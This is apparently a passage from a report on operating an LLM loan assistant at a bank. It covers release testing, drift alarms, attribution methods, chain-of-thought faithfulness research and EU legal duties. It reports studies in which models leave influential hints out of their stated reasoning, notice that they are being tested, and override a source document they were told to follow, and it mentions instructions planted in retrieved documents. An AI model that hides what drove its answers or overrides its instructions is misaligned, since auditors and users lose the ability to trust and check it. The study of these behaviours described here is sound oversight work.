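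*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, which first appeared in January 2026, is the clearest published demonstration that such tests are needed. It tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks and one run per case. The extraction task required returning data in a strict format with no surrounding text, and the retrieval task required answering from supplied sources with citations. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

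| Model and task | Original prompt | Short added instruction | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, retrieval | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, retrieval | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
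| Qwen 2.5, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

Generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its retrieval score from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have released that prompt. The fall in retrieval is very unlikely to be chance. Even if all four cases that failed before now passed, 21 others must have got worse, and by McNemar's test a split that uneven has a probability below one in 1,000. The smaller differences are weak evidence. Llama's rise from 19 to 22 could reflect only three changed cases, which would all change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

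The same person wrote the prompts and the tests. The retrieval checks measured groundedness crudely, by looking for citation marks and expected words. Larger models may also respond differently to the same changes.

Still, something similar happened with much stronger models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the length of its coding assistant's replies. The company tested the instruction for several weeks, found no decline and released it on 16 April 2026. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. In March, the company had released a bug that made the assistant lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions idle for over an hour. That bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use.

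Some 2026 models also voice suspicion that they are being tested, which makes test results a weaker guide to behavior in use.

A company can limit the damage from problems its tests miss by releasing changes gradually. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* advises giving a new version 5% to 10% of the traffic for one or two days. At 5%, the new version of the bank's assistant would handle about 330 requests in two days, which is enough to notice broken letters but too few to detect a 3-point drop.

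### Three causes of drift

Quality can also change when the bank has not released any changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that detecting this kind of drift takes between a day and several weeks.

| What changed | Example at the bank | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | An advertisement attracts many self-employed applicants | Live scores fall, but test scores stay the same |
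| Documents | Staff add a new rule and leave the old one in the index | Test scores fall with the live index, but not with a saved copy |
| The supplier's model | The supplier updates the model under the same name | Test scores fall even with the saved index and the same prompt |

To tell the causes apart, the bank has to run its test set regularly with both the live index and a saved copy. More than one thing may have changed at once, so the table is a starting point for an investigation.

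Companies can't count on their suppliers to announce changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that suppliers can alter a model's weights, safety policies or serving systems without changing the API endpoint customers use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token each time and looking for changes in the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved models with openly available weights, which customers might expect to be more stable.

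This check costs about 14 cents a year, so it is worth using where a supplier provides the probabilities. It can't show whether the answers got worse, so the bank should run its test set when the check detects a change.

### A weekly alarm

A control chart, an old tool from factory quality control, can monitor live answers. Suppose the bank's LLM judge normally passes 92% of them, which happens to equal the old version's test score. Each week the judge scores 1,000 answers drawn at random. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the standard lower limit for a normal pass rate *p* and a sample of *n*:

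*p* − 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For the bank, this comes to 89.4%, and a week below that triggers the alarm. There is also an upper limit of 94.6%, because a sudden improvement may mean that the judge has stopped working properly. SigmaXL, a statistics software company, calculates that a similar chart averages about 384 checks between false alarms, or more than seven years of weekly checks.

If the pass rate really fell to 89%, the alarm would have about a two-in-three chance of going off each week. Given the judge's accuracy from the previous section, that fall would mean the true error rate had doubled from 3.75% to 7.5%. A fall to 91% would take 23 weeks to detect on average. Extra rules, such as an alarm after nine weeks in a row on the same side of the normal rate, detect small changes sooner. In SigmaXL's example, they cut the average delay from 46 checks to 15 but tripled the number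 of false alarms.

The judge can drift as well, especially if its supplier updates the model behind it. After an alarm, the bank should have the judge rescore a batch of old answers. If those scores have also fallen, the judge has changed, and the loan assistant may be fine.

Many companies would change their systems again before a slow drift alarm went off. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that 70% of companies in regulated industries, and 41% of others, rebuilt or updated the software behind their agents at least every three months. Cleanlab, which sells tools for making AI more reliable, received 1,837 responses but based these figures on the 95 people who had agents in production. If about half of those 95 worked in regulated industries, each percentage has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. Cleanlab also uses "rebuild" and "update" interchangeably, so some of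 these changes may have been small.

Fewer than a third of the 95 respondents were satisfied with their observability and safeguards, and just over 60% planned to improve observability within a year. A bank that changes its assistant every quarter has to set a new baseline pass rate each time, and has only about 13 weeks to notice a decline before the next version. Its effort would be better spent on a larger test set than on a more sensitive alarm.

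## Explaining why a model gave an answer

Test scores and alarms show the bank how often its loan assistant is wrong, but an applicant who complains wants to know why it refused her. Prasad says explainability turns an output into "a defensible, auditable insight". For high-impact uses like loan decisions, Gartner wants companies to require "verifiable XAI tracing" that documents the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output.

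When the bank asks why the model gave its answer, it may want to know which document led to the refusal, what reasons the model wrote down, or what happened inside the model between the prompt and the answer. A company can test a document's influence by experiment. It can store the written reasons but can seldom confirm that they are the real ones. It usually can't look inside the model unless it runs the model itself.

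### Supporting an answer or causing it

Suppose the bank now puts the five best search results into the prompt instead of one, and the model writes a refusal letter that cites the 2026 income rule. A reader can check whether the rule supports the letter. But the model may have taken the letter's income figure from another document or from its training, and added the citation only because its instructions required one.

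In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to write it. The difference matters most when a model misreads a source. For example, if the assistant mistakes a minimum after-tax income for a before-tax one, no document supports its statement, so a search for support finds nothing, but a search for causes would lead to the sentence it misread.

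A model's memory of its training data makes the causes of its answers harder to find. If a model answers "Paris" both with and without a passage that names Paris, nobody can tell from the answer whether the passage mattered. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced such passages with ones that named a different answer. They used 113 questions that the small open model Llama-3.1-8B could answer without any passage. The model followed the contradicting passage on 63.7% of them and kept its original answer on 31.0%. When the prompt contained evidence for both answers, it kept its original answer on 64.6% and gave neither answer on 28.3%. On a larger set of questions, it followed the contradicting passage about 94% of the time, so one test isn't enough to show how a model treats documents in general.

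The bank can run this kind of test without access to the model's internals. It changes the minimum from €1,600 to €1,450 in a test copy of the rule and repeats the request. If the letter still gives €1,600, the number came from somewhere other than the rule.

### Removing passages and measuring the change

ContextCite, the method that gave its paper its name, works on all the passages in a prompt at once:

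1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, so that each sentence has a 50% chance of staying.
3. Measure how probable the model's original answer is with the sentences that remain.
4. Repeat this, for example 32 times, with a new random selection each time.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds of the answer by adding up a weight for each sentence present. A sentence's weight is its score.

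In one example, the prompt had 98 sentences and 32 repeats were enough. Trying every combination would have taken 2⁹⁸ runs, or about 3 × 10²⁹, which *SelfCite* (2025), a successor to ContextCite, calls infeasible. So few repeats can be enough because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement, and the fitting method sets most of the weights to zero.

To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They used two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 repeats, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including a method that removes one sentence at a time. In a separate test, they hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

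Scoring all 100,000 of the bank's monthly answers this way would take 3.2 million extra runs. Scoring 200 disputed refusals would take 6,400, which is much easier to justify.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that attributes a language model's answer to earlier text using the model's attention heads. These components assign a weight to each earlier piece of text as the model writes the next one. Averaging the weights across heads gives good attributions for some models and very bad ones for others, because the heads do different jobs. AT2 instead learns how much to rely on each head by removing text from a set of training examples. It can then attribute a new answer without removing anything. Its attributions were about as accurate as those from repeated removals and took several times less computation, but it needs access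 to the attention weights.

A source can score high and still be wrong. In the April refusal, the expired €2,000 rule would have scored high. That score would have faithfully explained a wrong decision and led the engineer straight to the fault.

### Sharing the credit between two passages

Removing one passage at a time can mislead when passages overlap. If the prompt contains two copies of the €1,600 rule, removing either copy leaves the answer unchanged, so both look irrelevant. ContextCite reduces this problem by removing many sentences together. Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with it by averaging a passage's contribution over every possible order of adding the passages.

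Suppose an applicant earns €1,500 a month in salary and €200 in rent. Passage A gives the minimum income as €1,600, and passage B states that rent counts as income. The assistant recommends accepting her. The probability of that answer is 0.10 with neither passage, 0.50 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.90 with both.

| Order of adding | Passage A adds | Passage B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
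| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two credits add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. On their own, A adds 0.40 and B adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when the model has both passages, and each passage's Shapley value includes half of it. Removing each passage in turn from the full prompt would give 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B, a total of 1.10, because that method counts the 0.30 twice.

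With two identical copies of a rule, either of which raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, each copy gets 0.40.

For *n* passages, write *v*(*S*) for the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the set of passages *S*. The credit for passage *i* is the sum, over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, of

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains why people choose this formula over simpler ones, such as dividing the credit equally among all relevant documents. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total; documents that contribute equally get equal credit; a document that never changes anything gets none; and if the total value is the sum of two parts, each document's credit is the sum of its credits for those parts. Because these conditions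 are about fairness, splitting the 0.30 in half is a convention, although the four probabilities in the example are measurements of the model.

The calculation also grows quickly. Five passages have 32 combinations, ten have 1,024 and 20 have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds the calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents, and warns against assuming that the documents are independent, since those retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

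*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed by measuring how well each source supports the answer. An LLM splits the answer into key points and scores each source's support for each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of the highest scores for each point, and each source's credit is then calculated arithmetically. This method handles overlapping sources well, but the credits don't show which sources caused the model to give the answer.

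### What planted hints show about stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the supplier releases this text, the bank can store it with the trace, which would seem to meet Gartner's demand to document the reasoning steps. Storing the text doesn't show that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the text mentions the hint when it changes the answer.

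Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

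In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

The jump from 25% or 39% to 70% is not evidence that models improved. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the judge that read the reasoning may have used a looser standard. Young also scored the same reasoning by another method, a keyword search followed by a panel of three LLM judges for the unclear cases. The two methods disagreed badly on some hints:

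| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to one LLM judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

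The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, even where the reasoning presented the answer as independently reached. The single judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A bank that reads "the model disclosed its reasons 97% of the time" in a supplier's brochure should therefore ask what counted as disclosure.

By the stricter measure, models' reasoning was least likely to reveal the influence of social pressure. This matters in lending because a loan file may contain a colleague's note that an applicant "looks weak", which could change the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

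Acknowledgements appear more often in a model's reasoning than in its final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A bank that stores only the refusal letter would lose most of these acknowledgements.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

A loan assistant gets much of its information from searches and databases rather than from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. They then counted how often,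 when an answer matched the user's views, the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it.

All 15 models acknowledged a cue less often when it came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less open when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history than when they had a plain summary. A second judge from another company gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main findings.

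Telling models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for only seven of the 15 models. For the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because the reasoning became less open about users' messages. A bank therefore can't rely on a prompt instruction to fix the problem.

These questions were about opinions, and the model might have given an answer that matched the cue even without it. Gema and colleagues reduced that risk by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. Loan decisions differ enough from opinion questions that the bank shouldn't apply the percentages to them, but the bank has reason to test its assistant with notes placed in the retrieved documents as well as in the request.

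### Asking the model afterwards

If the reasoning wasn't stored, the bank can't rely on asking the assistant why it refused the applicant. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that asking a model to explain its answer afterwards works poorly. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 lists had one item that almost always appeared, for example Einstein among the scientists. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. The reason was either extreme (a hatred of humans) or plausible (propagandists had exploited his name). Afterwards they asked the model why he was missing.

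| Model | Lists that kept the item, extreme reason | Lists that kept the item, plausible reason | Replies that gave the inserted reason, extreme | Replies that gave the inserted reason, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the item appeared more than 99% of the time. The written reasoning therefore had a strong effect on the answers, which is a reason to store it. The later explanations were much worse. Most gave a respectable reason unrelated to the inserted one, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

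The experiment is artificial because the researchers wrote the decisive sentence themselves. Still, reasoning recorded at the time of a refusal in April is clearly worth more to the bank than an explanation the model writes in June.

### Why a logged chain of reasoning isn't proof of cause

A model's written reason can match its answer without having produced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for faithful reasoning. The text must contain enough information to lead to the answer, the answer must depend on the text, and the prompt must affect the answer only through the text. Reasoning can meet any one of these and fail the others. For example, the loan assistant might write a correct comparison of two incomes while a colleague's note decides the outcome, and an auditor who read only the comparison would find no error.

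The auditor also needs the instructions the model received. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) looked at tasks in which a model had to stick to a source document of a kind that models tend to override. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. An auditor who doesn't know that the task was to report what the document said could mistake this for responsible caution. GPT-4o's most common failure was harder to spot, because its reasoning discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning texts classified as faithful.

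Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have concluded too much from experiments with planted hints. Any explanation in words leaves out most of what a model computes, so an unmentioned hint may make the explanation incomplete without making it false. In their own tests on three small models, the usual method labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful. Replacing those texts with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning had influenced the result. They also found that unmentioned hints affected the answers partly through the written text.

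Repeated attempts sometimes made a model more likely to mention the hint it had followed. When Gemma 3 4B followed a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data or formatting.

This is a good argument against dismissing written reasoning, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all of it is faithful. It helps less with a single decision. The bank has one record of the April refusal, and a reason missing from that record is still missing even if another 15 attempts would have mentioned it. If a reason appears in the record, the bank has a lead to test. If a reason such as the applicant's nationality doesn't appear, the bank has learned very little about whether it mattered, and has to change the nationality in a test copy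 of the application to find out.

### Probes and attribution graphs

Written reasoning is an output, so some researchers instead study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier meant to identify one particular fact from these numbers.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows how researchers build a probe. They collect reasoning the model wrote while solving problems itself and reasoning it wrote after they gave it the answer and asked for a convincing argument. They record the activations at the end of each text, compress them to 50 numbers and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe might only learn to recognize a persuasive style, so it is useful to have a second set of cases in which a hint changed the model's answer from wrong to right but the model never mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

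Probes can recover facts that a model's output gets wrong. Sisodia describes work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, whose probes extract statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from a model's activations. Though trained on simple English sentences, the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When the researchers used malicious instructions or hidden triggers to distort the model's answers, the probes reflected the text more accurately than the answers did.

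A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. Yu and colleagues found a clear example when they measured how far the activations moved in response to a passage that contradicted the model's memory. This distance predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory with an AUROC of 0.960, against 0.868 for ContextCite and 0.593 for a measure that kept only the movement along one main direction. But when they altered the activations, pushing along that direction changed the model's choices more selectively than an equally large push based on the distance.

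In a test on another model, OLMo 2, the same kind of push changed 215 of 1,000 choices. Changing the activations and watching the answer change is much stronger evidence of a cause than prediction alone.

Attribution graphs are meant to show the whole chain of steps that leads to a model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. A model's own components are hard to interpret, so researchers train a substitute for some of them, built from features that more often correspond to a recognizable idea. They run one prompt through this replacement model and draw a graph that links the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the possible next words. The strength of each link is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the weight of the connection. The researchers then remove the weak links so that the graph is small enough for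 a person to read.

The researchers first used the method to study simple behaviours in an 18-layer language model. When Anthropic (2025) released its tools for popular open-weight models, it described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's internal steps. Each graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and covers only one prompt. The method also takes skilled work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reads images and text, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

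Other researchers look for the parts of a model that produce a specific behaviour. For example, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) ran the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, to find the components involved in adding a citation. This could eventually help a bank judge citations, but the research used short factual questions and does not provide a service that can explain 200 refusals a month.

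### What a customer of a closed model can check

A company that reaches a closed model through an interface sends text and gets text back. The activations, attention weights and connections stay on the supplier's computers, so the company can't probe them or use them to draw a graph. Some suppliers also withhold the reasoning text or provide only a summary. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study because they could not access the reasoning.

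| Method | What it needs | Through a text-only interface |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the retrieved documents | The application's own trace | Yes |
| Changing or removing one passage | The same model version and prompt | Yes, by repeating the request |
| ContextCite | The probability of a chosen answer | No, unless the supplier provides it |
| AT2 | Attention weights | No |
| Reading the stated reasoning | The reasoning text | Only if the supplier releases it |
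| Probes and attribution graphs | Activations, and for graphs also the model's weights | No |

If the bank doesn't have the probability of a refusal, it can estimate it by running the application 20 times with the old income rule in the prompt and 20 times without it. If the assistant refuses 19 times with the rule and twice without it, the rule clearly affected the decision. The bank should run this test soon after a complaint, because a later version of the model may treat the documents differently.

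If the bank ran an open-weight model, it could inspect that model's internals, but not those of other models. A graph from Gemma doesn't explain why Claude or GPT refused to answer. The supplier could analyse its own model on request, but the bank would have to trust the result, which shouldn't be enough to call it "verifiable".

Gartner's demand is reasonable for source data but too ambitious for reasoning steps. A company can show which documents the model received and, by rerunning the model, which of them changed the answer. If the supplier of a closed model allows it, the company can also record what the model wrote about its reasoning, but it can't verify that the model reached the answer that way.

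### How explanations affect the people who read them

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three tasks, with people helped by an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

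Later experiments with language models had similar results. In 2024 Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims, some with a search engine and some with an LLM's explanation. People using the explanations worked faster and were similarly accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but was not clearly better than the search engine.

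In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they also saw sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. This is a reason to show a loan officer the income rule itself, with its date, next to the assistant's reasons.

Most of these participants were not experts checking cases in their own field, so the bank should test its own staff. It could show them a mix of correct and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and measure how often they accept each kind. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of correct recommendations from 90% to 95% and of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. At the earlier example's 3.75% error rate, that would save about 4,800 needless second looks a month but let through 750 more errors. Overall agreement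 with the assistant would rise, so a manager who tracked only that number would think the explanations were working.

### Why partial explanations are still worth keeping

An engineer can find a fault without a complete account of the model. If the stored reasoning for the April refusal mentions a minimum of €2,000, she can search the documents for that figure, find the expired rule, remove it and run the request again. The rerun shows whether the rule caused the refusal, so if the reasoning was misleading, she finds out within a few minutes.

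Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal problems that don't show in its final answer. Sisodia reports that OpenAI researchers ran 13 evaluations and found that in nearly all of them, the reasoning was a much better guide to misbehaviour than the model's actions alone. Longer reasoning was generally more informative.

Auditors can use the same records if they claim only what the records show. A trace can show that the model received the expired rule and wrote that the applicant's income was too low. It can also reveal contradictions, such as a letter whose stated reason differs from the stored reasoning. It can't show that nothing else influenced the decision, and whether it legally counts as an explanation is a separate question.

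A bank could adopt a narrower version of Gartner's recommendation. For every loan decision, the application would keep the retrieved documents, the instructions and any reasoning the supplier releases, and would label that reasoning as the model's own statement. For every disputed refusal, an engineer would change or remove the documents that seem to have mattered, repeat the request several times and store the results with the complaint.

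## Meeting legal demands for records and explanations

The woman whose loan the bank refused in April may have a legal right to know why, and a regulator may want to see the records behind the decision. European and American rules differ in detail, but they mostly require records of what a system did and true reasons for its decisions, in plain language. None of the rules described here requires a bank to trace a model's internal steps.

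### Who answers for the loan assistant under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. National Law Review notes that credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A listed system can be exempt if it only does minor preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. Judging whether someone earns enough for a loan probably counts as profiling, so the bank should treat its assistant as high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

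The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The bank wrote the assistant's instructions, connected it to the lending rules and put it into use, so the bank is both provider and deployer. If the bank had bought a finished assistant, the seller would normally be the provider.

| Duty | If the bank built the assistant | If the bank bought it |
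|---|---|---|
| Build in logging (Article 12) | Bank | Seller |
| Keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Bank | Each keeps the logs it controls |
| Write instructions for users (Article 13) | Bank | Seller |
| Monitor performance under a written plan (Article 72) | Bank | Seller; the bank monitors its own use |
| Explain a decision to the applicant (Article 86) | Bank | Bank |
| Document the underlying model (Article 53) | Model's supplier | Model's supplier |

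The model's supplier must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. This duty began on 2 August 2025, though suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The supplier does not have to tell an applicant why the model recommended a refusal.

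The bank can ask for more by contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) added a provision that breaches of this article can lead to a fine. This gives the bank more leverage when it asks for notice of model updates or for the model's reasoning text, although the Act does not entitle it to either.

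### What to log and for how long

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The article does not mention prompts, retrieved documents or model versions. The appliedAI Institute finds no specific guidance in the Act on which data to record, and suggests drift detection as one way to use the logs for monitoring.

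Article 12 contains one detailed list of what to record: the start and end of each use, the database the system checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, gives almost the same list as a minimum for all high-risk systems. A bank that followed the guide could record who approved each refusal but not which income rule the assistant had read.

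The bank has to work out what to log from the purposes in Article 12. A log of times, token counts and status codes would have shown the April refusal as a normal request, so it would do little to help anyone identify a risk. The bank should therefore log which documents the assistant retrieved and the versions of those documents, the model and the instructions. Logging only a 1% sample would be hard to defend for the same reason.

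Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, which may mean a longer period. Under Article 18, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use.

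### Instructions for users and monitoring after sale

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits, how people should oversee it and how to read its logs. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so it is difficult to read the article as requiring a particular XAI method.

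The bank built the assistant for its own staff, so its loan officers are the main readers of the instructions. They would need to know, for example, that the assistant can cite an expired rule as if it still applied, and where to look up the current rule.

Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The bank's weekly quality chart, human review sample and release tests would supply much of this data. The Parliament and Council dropped plans for a compulsory template so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organization. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

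### The postponed dates and the exception for existing systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

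The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 86 are outside those sections, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the two articles probably have no practical effect on the loan assistant before then. A court could disagree, which is one reason for the bank to start answering requests for explanations now.

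Systems already in use get a further exception. If the bank's assistant was in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Friendlier wording in the refusal letters probably wouldn't count as significant, but a new model that assesses applicants differently might. If companies keep updating their AI as often as Cleanlab's survey found, many systems could lose this exemption fairly soon, depending on how strictly regulators interpret "significant".

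### What an applicant in the EU can ask for

The applicant can already request information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, without waiting for the AI Act. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and its Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The bank normally has one month to reply.

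In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what such information should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment, and another court then asked the Court of Justice what an adequate explanation would be.

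According to the Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the ruling requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but not to disclose the algorithm. The customer should be able to understand which of her data the company used and how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person can't follow them. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret has to give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

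In the April refusal, the assistant compared the applicant's income of €1,750 with a minimum of €2,000, so an income of €2,000 would have met the test. The words "actually applied" matter here because a letter quoting the current minimum of €1,600 would misstate the basis for the decision, even though it would describe the bank's policy correctly.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made entirely by automated means, so a bank may argue that it does not apply when a loan officer signs every refusal. In its earlier *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox explains. The bank's assistant is internal, so the cases are not identical. Still, the bank's defence is weak if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation without checking it.

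Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a person took part. The applicant can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the provider only has to supply the information the deployer needs to write this explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

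The new EU Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers many consumer loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, it must explain the assessment clearly on request, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also give their own view and ask a person to review the decision. The directive is therefore probably more important than Article 86 for the bank's small loans.

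### Keeping traces without keeping too much personal data

The GDPR also limits what the bank may store. The bank should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and delete the data when that purpose ends. At 100,000 requests a month, six months of full traces would hold the financial details from 600,000 applications. Replacing each name with a code reduces the damage from a leak, but the traces remain personal data as long as the bank can link the codes to applicants.

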